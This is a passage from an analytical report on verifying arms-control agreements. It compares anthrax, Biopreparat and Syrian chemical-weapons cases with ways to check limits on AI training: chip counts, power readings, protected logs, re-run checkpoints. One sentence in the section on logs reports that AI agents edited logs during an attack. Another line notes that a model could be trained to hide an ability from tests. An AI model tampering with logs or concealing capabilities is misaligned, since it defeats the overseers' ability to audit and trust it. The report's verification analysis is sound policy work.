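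The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended military reserve classes there that began on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Airport weather records showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of 2 April, but fewer than 2 per cent of the wind reports for the rest of the month gave that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April.

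This is strong evidence because infections from contaminated meat would not be expected to follow the wind. The map also suggested that the same cloud had killed the livestock that Soviet officials had presented as the source of the outbreak.

But the map showed only that anthrax had escaped from the compound. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a better vaccine, and the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive work. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, too little to show whether the facility was producing weapons. They wrote that it was still unknown what the staff had been doing there and what had caused the release. So 15 years after the outbreak, careful detective work had traced the anthrax to its source but had not established whether anyone had violated the treaty.

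### Biopreparat

The answer to that question came mostly from insiders. The Soviet government created Biopreparat in the early 1970s, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The organisation made vaccines and medicines but also secretly developed biological weapons, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

US satellites photographed many of Biopreparat's institutes, but medical research could explain most of what the images showed. In the 1980s the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, citing Sverdlovsk and yellow rain. It was right about the secret programme, although its yellow rain evidence was poor.

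In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to France. He told British officials that Biopreparat was developing weapons, including a form of plague. The British and American governments raised this privately with Moscow, which denied it but agreed to let specialists visit. In January 1991 a British and American team toured four sites and left with stronger suspicions but no proof, because their hosts restricted what they could see and described the work as defensive.

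Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme. He told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk release happened because workers forgot to replace an exhaust filter. The Russian government also acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme after joining the convention. But Western inspectors had still not visited Compound 19 when PBS Frontline published Alibekov's account.

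A defector's account can be wrong or exaggerated, and specialists dispute some of Alibekov's more dramatic claims. But Pasechnik's account explained what the satellite images had left open, and Alibekov, who had held a different position in the organisation, later supported it. A secret shared by thousands of people may not get out soon. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before anyone as senior as Pasechnik defected.

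### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria is the best test of what inspectors can do without a defector's help, because it had legally accepted inspections. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 26 locations and 27 production facilities. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of all declared chemicals and facilities, but its inspectors found that the declaration did not match what they saw on site. By September 2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

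The disputes were often about small physical traces. Inspectors found an unexpected compound in a sample from a site in Barzah. Laboratories said it could be a breakdown product of a nerve agent or of another chemical in the treaty's most tightly controlled category. Two years later Syria had still not explained it adequately, according to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). Inspectors raised 26 such issues from 2014 onwards and resolved only seven.

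The OPCW could still conclude that Syria's declaration was not accurate and complete without finding a hidden bomb, because the convention requires a state to declare everything. The investigations of attacks also helped to show that Syria had a secret programme. In 2020 the OPCW's attribution team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017, about three years after the government had supposedly given up its whole stockpile. This meant that Syria had kept or made sarin in secret. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored these weapons and what else it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organisation.

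President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. More than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been connected with chemical weapons. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's OPCW representative, told Reuters (2026) that the munitions resembled those used in deadly gas attacks during the war. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026) quotes him as saying that there were more than 70 munitions and that teams had also found ingredients for sarin.

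In June the new government declared another production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions. In August OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria they had verified since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that the bombs did not contain sarin. They belonged to the treaty's third category, which covers unfilled munitions and devices. An empty chemical bomb is still strong evidence of a weapons programme, because it has no peaceful use, but it does not show how much nerve agent the old government kept.

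The new authorities have also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents. Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks, said they cover the manufacture, storage and transport of chemical agents and identify people who ordered their use (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). Such records could show who authorised what, which soil samples can't. But they come from a government with good reason to blame its predecessor, so investigators will need to compare them with physical evidence and testimony. The records also have gaps. Foreign minister Asaad al-Shaibani said Assad's government had hidden or destroyed some of them (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

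Even with a cooperative government, the work has gone slowly. In early 2026 the Syrian army began investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. At a Security Council meeting in September, Greece and a group of African members noted that 19 issues were still open (transcript in United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that it believes is for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

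The finds have not convinced Russia. At the same meeting its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that he saw no clear evidence tying the discoveries to the old government. This is a weak explanation for aerial bombs, since the armed groups had no air force. Russia accepts the new government's cooperation, and had welcomed the OPCW's decision in July to restore Syria's rights, but it still disputes what that cooperation has revealed about Assad.

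### How the disputes ended

| Case | Start | What changed the dispute | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Outbreak, April 1979 | Yeltsin's statement, May 1992 | 13 years |
| | | Map of the cases, November 1994 | 15 years |
| Biopreparat | Founded in the early 1970s | Pasechnik's defection, 1989 | About 15 years |
| | | Russian admission, 1992 | Nearly 20 years |
| Syria's undeclared weapons | Declaration, 2013 | Fall of Assad, December 2024 | 11 years |
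| | | Discovery of munitions, May 2026 | Over 12 years |

Attack investigations were often much faster. The UN mission confirmed the use of sarin in Ghouta in less than four weeks, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism attributed the Khan Shaykhun attack in under seven months. The Kafr Zeita case took more than nine years, but the attribution team finished within two years of starting.

In all three secret programmes, the decisive evidence came after an insider talked or the government changed. This includes Meselson's map, which his team could make only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russian officials let them in. These cases may make secret programmes look easier to prove than they are, because the table cannot include a programme that nobody ever exposed.

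Inspectors can sometimes do better, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched for a biological weapons programme that Iraq denied having. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not account for the rest. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected the following month. It took the inspectors about four years to get the first admission, and they did it by comparing purchases with lawful needs, without finding any bombs. But they worked in a defeated country under sanctions, with far more power to demand answers than an inspectorate would normally have.

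### Whether AI training belongs with the secret programmes

AI training resembles a secret weapons programme more than an attack. Nobody outside has to be hurt, the evidence is in buildings that the accused controls, and inspectors need to know whether they have seen everything. Delay could matter even more than it did with weapons. Syria's bombs could still be destroyed after 12 years, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy in minutes. If investigators proved the violation years later, they might be unable to tell whether they had found every copy.

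A large data centre is much easier to see than a weapons laboratory. Less than a gram of anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and a workshop that makes such quantities can fit inside an ordinary building. A very large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors might therefore only have to check a short list of sites rather than search a whole country, although a state could try to spread a run over many smaller sites.

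But US officials knew about buildings in the Soviet cases too. They named the Sverdlovsk facility soon after they learned of the outbreak, and satellites had photographed Biopreparat's institutes, but they knew too little about the work inside. The usefulness of being able to see data centres therefore depends on the rule. If an agreement limited the number of chips at a site, a count could show a violation directly. To check a limit on the size of a single training run, inspectors would need to know how the operator had used the chips, which a photograph of the building would do little to show.

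An agreement could narrow this gap by making states declare their chips and account for how they use them. Inspectors could then look for discrepancies, as they did with Iraq's growth medium and Syria's declaration, without first finding the prohibited run. But a state with something to hide could admit each discrepancy only when inspectors found it, call it an oversight and correct the declaration, as Syria did for years.

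## The traces that AI training and deployment leave

How much inspectors could learn from a state's account of its chips depends on what a training run leaves behind. During training, thousands of specialised chips process a huge collection of text, images or other data in small batches. After each batch, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and exchange the results over a fast network. The operator periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work, and the last copy is the finished model.

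This work leaves nine main kinds of trace.

| Trace | What it can show | How long it lasts | Can the operator alter it? | Does it need an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Who has enough chips for a large run | Years | Hard to alter sales records, easier to move chips | Only for a full registry |
| Buildings and cooling | That a large data centre exists | Years | Hard to alter, possible to hide | No |
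| Electricity use | That equipment was running | As long as someone keeps the meter readings | Hard if an independent supplier keeps them | Only for meters inside the building |
| Network traffic | Whether chips worked together on one job | Moments, unless a device records it | Yes, by tampering with the device | Yes |
| Workload logs | Which jobs ran, when and on which chips | Until someone deletes them | Easily, without special protection | Yes, for complete and protected logs |
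| Checkpoints | How the model changed during training | Until someone deletes them | Yes | Yes, for a complete set |
| Finished model | What the model can do | Indefinitely | Yes, by training it further | Yes, unless the developer publishes it |
| Outputs | How the model behaves | As long as a user keeps them | Yes, by changing the model or editing the text | Not for public services |
| Staff | What the run was for and who ordered it | Decades | People can lie, forget or give in to threats | No, but legal protection helps |

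### Chips, buildings and electricity

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Sellers, shippers and buyers each hold records of a sale, so no single party can secretly alter them all. But nobody has centrally tracked the millions of chips already in use, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen ones to be hard to find because they look like other computer equipment from a distance.

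An inspector who found a missing chip would learn little about how it had been used. Its working memory is lost when the power goes off, so a chip that spent three months on a prohibited run looks the same as one used for weather forecasting. By contrast, more than seven years after the attack at Kafr Zeita, the paint on the cylinder still held a compound formed by chlorine.

Large data centres are easier to find than chips. Many have their own electrical substations, and satellites can photograph the buildings and detect their heat. Water use is a less dependable sign because some data centres don't use evaporative cooling, which takes roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres an hour per megawatt, according to figures quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work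 if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. For smaller sites, they prefer tracking the chips from the factory.

Electricity use shows that the equipment in a building was running, but it is only a rough guide to how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical maximum rate, depending on the job and the software. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the rate of work varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Patterns in power use may help to distinguish training a model from using one, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state were trying to mislead the inspectors.

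### Network traffic, logs and checkpoints

While a model trains, its chips constantly exchange results, so heavy traffic among thousands of chips suggests that they are working on one job. The traffic disappears at once unless a device called a network tap copies it, and if the traffic is encrypted, the copy is unreadable without the key. Baker and colleagues think manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips before taps could copy all the traffic between them.

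Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. Operators could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but would be very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors could then check the connections, which is easier than reconstructing what passed through them.

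Logs could show much more directly what the chips did. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects that an agreement could compel data centres to produce logs of how operators had used them. Without an agreement, operators keep whatever logs they need for billing and fixing faults. Anyone who controls the machine can edit an ordinary log, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack.

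To prevent this, operators could give the other side a hash of each log as soon as they made it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would produce a different code. But like the seal on a soil sample, a hash can show only that nobody altered the log after the operator handed over the hash, not that the log was accurate to begin with.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' text inputs to a large model for a month would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them. Privacy is a greater obstacle to keeping the data than cost. Some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored, and Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep usage data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong. An investigator who arrived months later would then have no usage data to examine. The OPCW was able to keep the Kafr Zeita cylinder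 for years partly because doing so raised no privacy concerns.

Checkpoints are the most useful of the operator's files, because an investigator can use them to repeat part of the training and check whether the result matches. Developers save some checkpoints for their own purposes, but they have no reason to keep a complete set once the model is finished.

### The model, its outputs and the people who built it

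A finished model's weights don't record how many operations were used to train it. A very capable model suggests a large training run, but better data or more efficient methods can produce a similar model with less computing. Testers can examine what the model does, but AI capabilities are still outpacing their ability to test them, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper, which the institute also published.

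Anyone can collect outputs from a public AI service, and outputs are part of the evidence in the dispute over the Chinese model Kimi K3. But they show only part of what a developer is doing. Baker and colleagues point out that testing public services would miss models that a state uses in secret. Testing might also fail to show whether a model gave a dangerous answer because its developer deliberately removed the safeguards or because they never worked well.

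Staff can supply details missing from the files, such as a run's purpose and who approved it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers that introduced several models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who would know something, such as the people who built the data centres. But a state could restrict knowledge of a prohibited run to a small, closely watched group, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number of engineers needed. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, stayed secret for years with a far larger staff.

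Buildings, electricity bills and chip sales are traces that arise without anyone's agreement, but they mostly show that a state could have carried out a large run. Evidence of what the chips actually computed would come mostly from records that the operator can choose not to keep. In a sarin attack, by contrast, the most specific trace forms in the victims' blood whether or not the attacker wants it to. The premise that AI violations leave less specific traces is therefore right if there is no agreement on record-keeping. With such an agreement, the records could be more detailed than anything a chemist can recover from soil.

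### How big a prohibited run would be

The number of chips a run needs depends on its size, the speed of the chips and the time available.

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, using Nvidia's H100 chip. Baker and colleagues put the H100's maximum speed at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and say that developers commonly achieve about half the theoretical maximum in training.

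10²⁶ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 13,000 chips

This speed applies to calculations with 8-bit numbers. With the more precise 16-bit numbers that many developers use, the chip is half as fast, and the run would need about 26,000 chips.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. On the rough assumption that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together use as much again, 13,000 chips need about 18 megawatts, which is about what 15,000 American homes use on average, and 26,000 chips need about 36 megawatts. A site like that is far too large for an ordinary office, but many lawful data centres are this size.

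The run also needs only a small share of the world's chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 million and 2 million H100s in 2024. If a registry lost track of 1% of them, the missing chips would be enough for the 8-bit run.

| H100s available | Time for 10²⁶ operations, using 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | About 234 days |
| 13,000 | About 90 days |
| 100,000 | About 12 days |

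By early 2025, leading AI developers were close to using hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Baker and colleagues. A developer of that size could complete the run in less than two weeks, between lawful jobs, and newer, faster chips would shorten it further. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could prevent runs of a fixed size indefinitely. They think verifiers could still monitor the most advanced work while governments prepare for the risks.

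Investigators could also compare the work an operator declares with the time its chips were running, a method that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. In an invented example, meters show that 13,000 H100s ran for the full 90 days, or 28 million chip-hours. The operator's logs list jobs totaling 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At half the maximum speed, those jobs should have taken about 17 million chip-hours, leaving 11 million unexplained.

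The operator may have carried out a hidden run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or it may have declared everything but used software so inefficient that the chips reached only 30 per cent of their maximum speed. The meter readings would be the same in both cases. Baker and colleagues suggest helping less efficient operators to reach the expected speed, and comparing detailed power patterns with those that the declared jobs should produce. Either measure could reduce this uncertainty, but they still expect margins of error large enough to hide a small run.

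### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could check the logs' accuracy by repeating some of the logged work. The operator would first record its code, training data and a series of checkpoints. The inspectors would pick some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, they would load the earlier checkpoint onto computers that both sides trusted, run the training from there with the recorded data and compare the result with the later checkpoint. If the two matched, the operator had probably done that piece of work as declared. Inspectors could check a deployed model similarly, by rerunning a sample of users' questions and comparing the answers.

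The match is not always exact, because chips round as they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues think engineers could eliminate these differences when a model is answering questions. In some training experiments they review, the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false record.

Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the work to have a good chance of finding a violation. If a fraction f of the logged segments is illicit and the inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one illicit segment is

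1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the work is illicit, checking 60 randomly chosen segments gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. If only 1 per cent is illicit, 60 checks give about a 45 per cent chance, and inspectors would need about 300 to reach 95 per cent. If the operator had recorded a run in 10,000 equal segments, 60 checks would mean repeating 0.6 per cent of the computing.

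These figures hold only if the logs are complete. If an operator leaves a prohibited run out of the logs, inspectors can't select any part of it to re-run, so the operator could pass every test and still be cheating. Syria similarly declared some of its chemical weapons sites and left others out. Inspectors therefore need to combine re-running with some count of chip time, which would reveal that work was missing.

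The figures also depend on inspectors recognising a violation when they see one. A state might admit to four small runs but deny carrying out one large one. Inspectors could re-run sample segments from all four and find that every segment matched, but still not know whether the four were parts of a single run. The checkpoints might help more. If each run after the first began with the final weights of the previous one, it would be hard to argue that they were separate. But the agreement would still have to define such a series as one run.

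False alarms matter too, as they did with yellow rain. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware faults cause one honest segment in a thousand to mismatch. Then 60 checks of an entirely honest operator would produce at least one mismatch about 6 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of an operator's work were illicit, the figure would be about 96 per cent, so at least one mismatch is only about 16 times as likely with this operator as with the honest one. Inspectors can rerun a mismatched segment as often as they like, and a random fault is unlikely to recur. A laboratory can repeat a test on a soil sample only until the soil runs out.

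A determined state might also fabricate records of work it never did. Researchers have designed extra tests to catch this, but Baker and colleagues say the experiments so far have been limited and that new forms of deception might defeat the tests. Nobody yet knows how well re-running would work against a government with a large budget and a strong reason to cheat.

### What three proposals consider ready

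Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, any of which could in principle work alone. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These could start soonest, although it is unclear how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

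Chip security is one of the hardest problems. In 2020 researchers broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They found far less spending on research, with grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one of the main approaches and a 2025 announcement of a further $2 million to $10 million for work on chip-based controls.

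Scher and Thiergart would begin with physical inspections. International inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras with existing technology, if governments let them in. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that secure chips able to report their own location were at least two years away. In 2026 MIRI still thought chips needed better protection against tampering, because a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a current chip. Scher and Thiergart also consider it difficult to verify that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run. They say that re-running its work would require computers that both governments trusted, which they call "a tall order".

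*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, rates whether states could verify different kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. The outlook is best for rules on computing in data centres, which go from "No" to "Yes". Verifying them would require special hardware in data centres and a jointly trusted facility for checking confidential work. The report gives this rating even though it assumes that states can train large models across many small sites and will use AI for secret military work. Rules on AI-enabled weapons only go from "Very limited" to "Limited".

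| Proposal | Usable soon | Needs years of work | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | Secure chips, network taps, power sensors | Most checks on small-scale use of AI |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors counting chips, cameras in data centres | Chips that report their location, jointly trusted computers | Finding hidden chips, testing models for many important properties |
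| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on computing in data centres | Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons |

According to all three proposals, it is possible to verify an AI agreement, but states could not yet verify a limit on training with technical methods alone. The proposals are not independent, because Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper. MIRI also wants governments to be able to halt AI development, which gives it a reason to hope that verification can work. The proposals are engineering judgments rather than results, and no pair of rival governments has yet tried such a system on working data centres.

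Even a monitoring system that works might measure the wrong thing. Daley supports monitoring large training runs for now because they need so many chips and so much power. But some models become more capable when they use more computing to answer each question, without any new training run. A state could comply fully with a limit on training while its models continued to improve.

### Deployment and the Kargu-2

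A model that took thousands of chips to train can often run on a single server with eight chips. Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they expect power sensors to miss much smaller activities. They think secure chips and network taps might eventually do better, because they could track where a model's weights were and how they were being used.

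A harmful deployment may have a victim, who can keep evidence that the accused doesn't control. A company that suffers a cyberattack, for example, has its own network logs. But these may show only what the attacker did on the company's network. If an agreement required a person to approve each attack, the logs would probably not show whether anyone had.

The same problem arose with a drone in Libya. In March 2021, the UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on the country reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, along with supply convoys, during their retreat from Tripoli the previous year. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish-made drone that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. The experts said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability they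 called "fire, forget and find".

The UN report explained what the weapons could do, but it did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or say that one had killed anybody. Even so, some news outlets presented the episode as perhaps the first time that a machine had decided by itself to attack people. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

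The report included photographs of a downed Kargu-2. They were good evidence that somebody had brought the weapon into Libya despite the embargo, because the drone had no other way to get there. But they were almost no help in determining whether a person or the software had chosen the target, since the motors, the explosive and the damage would be the same in either case.

Physical measurements have solved a similar problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different warhead arrangements. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harm before it happens. That claim is too broad if it covers training,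 since inspectors can count chips and measure power. But it fits the Kargu-2 well, because the difference between a lawful and an unlawful attack could be a single software setting.

Other evidence might show who chose the target. The drone's memory could contain a record of the attack, if it survived the explosion. The operator's control station might have recorded the video and the commands, but the accused would probably have the station. A third party monitoring radio signals might notice that nobody was sending commands to the drone when it struck. Even then, an operator could have chosen the target before jamming cut the connection. The person who launched the drone would know, if investigators could find them and they were willing to talk.

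A treaty could require every autonomous weapon to record who selected its target and to store the record somewhere that survives the attack. Armed forces would have strong reasons to object, because the record could also reveal how their weapons recognise targets and where they fail. But if the experts now drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons include a rule on human control without requiring such a record, investigators will often have no physical evidence of whether anyone broke the rule.

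## Dual use and innocent explanations

Compliance with a rule on human control of weapons depends on who made a decision, and a decision leaves fewer traces than an explosion. The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had a similar problem. Industry needs many of the chemicals they wanted to keep out of war, so the negotiators made a chemical's legality depend on what its holder intends to do with it.

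### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon

The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the convention permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

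Chlorine at a waterworks is therefore lawful, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to release it over a town. A limit on quantity could not have separated the two uses, because industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year and the attackers at Kafr Zeita needed only an ordinary industrial cylinder. The criterion also covers poisons that the negotiators had never heard of. When somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not yet include Novichoks, but the attack still broke the treaty.

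Inspectors can't observe intent, but they can check whether the types and quantities of material fit the stated purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has similar wording, and inspectors in Iraq made the same kind of comparison when they asked why the country had imported so much growth medium. Under the chemical convention, a state also may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most tightly controlled chemicals, which include sarin, and must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals. Chlorine isn't on any of the convention's lists, so investigators have to infer its purpose from the circumstances, such as the fin and steel disc added to the Kafr Zeita cylinder.

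Sometimes the circumstances don't settle whether a use was lawful. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia did not deny using the gas, but there was disagreement over whether this counted as law enforcement. The convention's members did not vote until December 2021 that releasing such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with that purpose. Better laboratory work would not have resolved the question sooner, because nobody disputed the chemistry.

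### Measurable lines and purposes

An AI agreement could follow the same approach and ban training for certain purposes, such as attacking other countries' networks. It could instead ban something inspectors can count, whatever its purpose. The choice affects how strongly the same evidence would indicate a violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and that protected logs and power readings show a run of 3 × 10²⁶. If 90 per cent of runs that size and 0.1 per cent of runs within the limit would produce such records, the likelihood ratio is 900. The operator could not defend the run by saying that the model forecasts the weather, because the ban applies whatever the model's purpose.

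Now suppose the agreement bans training models for cyberattacks, and equally good records show a developer training a model on thousands of software flaws. People who defend networks need such models too. If 95 per cent of attack projects and 80 per cent of defensive ones would use this data, an attack project is only about 1.2 times as likely as a defensive one to use it. The investigators know as much about what the chips did as in the first case, but under this rule lawful work produces nearly the same records.

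A measurable rule loses much of its advantage for runs close to the limit. If inspectors' readings typically err by 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations either way, a reading of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is less than twice as likely to come from a run of that size as from a lawful run of 0.9 × 10²⁶. Negotiators can reduce the problem by setting the limit at a level where few developers want to work, or by requiring a licence well below the level that worries them.

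| What the rule limits | Evidence that could be decisive | How the accused might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at one site | A physical count | Spread the chips over more sites |
| Computing in one run | Protected logs and meter readings far above the limit | Call one run several runs |
| What a model can do | Tests on the model itself | Dispute the test, or train the model to hide the ability |
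| Where training data came from | A match between the training data and another company's records | Say that the text came from a third party |
| Purpose | Orders, plans and testimony | Describe the work as defensive or civilian |

The US government adopted a rule with a countable limit on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centres must obtain a licence before providing Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At the speed assumed earlier for 8-bit calculations, 750 H100s would need more than four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below what a large run requires. An inspector could count chips to determine whether a contract exceeded the threshold, although a customer could try to divide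 its business among several providers. The Commerce Department may still consider purpose when deciding whether to grant a licence, because it will review requests case by case, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains.

Limits on things that can be counted, such as chips, are easier to adjudicate because they ignore the purpose of the work, even though purpose is what people care about. They forbid some harmless work and permit some dangerous work, and they permit more dangerous work as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses quantities to decide what states must declare and purpose to decide what is banned, and an AI agreement could do the same. It would then be easy to catch a state that exceeded its declared number of chips, but a state that stayed within that number and trained a model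 for sabotage would be about as hard to convict as under a rule based on purpose alone.

### The charge against Moonshot

There has been no AI treaty dispute to test this, but one accusation is similar enough to be useful. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3. Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. Fable was the most advanced model from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used other GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

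The first accusation concerned a company's terms of service and, in the White House's view, its intellectual property. The second concerned American export controls. China had agreed to none of these rules, and neither accusation alleged a breach of an international agreement.

The White House also had to explain why this distillation was wrong, because developers routinely distil models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios said that legitimate distillation, which produces smaller and more efficient models, plays "a vital role" in open innovation. He objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation to steal American IP" (quoted in Hamit, 2026). This distinction resembles the general purpose criterion, since the same activity is lawful or not depending on its aim. But Kratsios gave no number for "large-scale", and the US government had no list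 of permitted purposes that China had accepted.

Covert access is also weaker evidence of guilt here than it looks. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so even a programmer in Beijing who only wanted help with code would have to use an intermediary or hide where the request came from.

American companies and officials had been making similar charges for more than a year. The Indian Express describes the first prominent one, over DeepSeek's R1 model, and Just Security describes OpenAI's later complaint to a congressional committee. Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* covers the White House's April memo, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers Anthropic's June letter to two senators.

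| Date | Accuser | Accused | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Copied an OpenAI model to build R1 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Staff evaded access limits to collect outputs |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| April 2026 | White House | Entities based mainly in China | Used tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
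| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts |

### Logs, watermarks and a model that calls itself Claude

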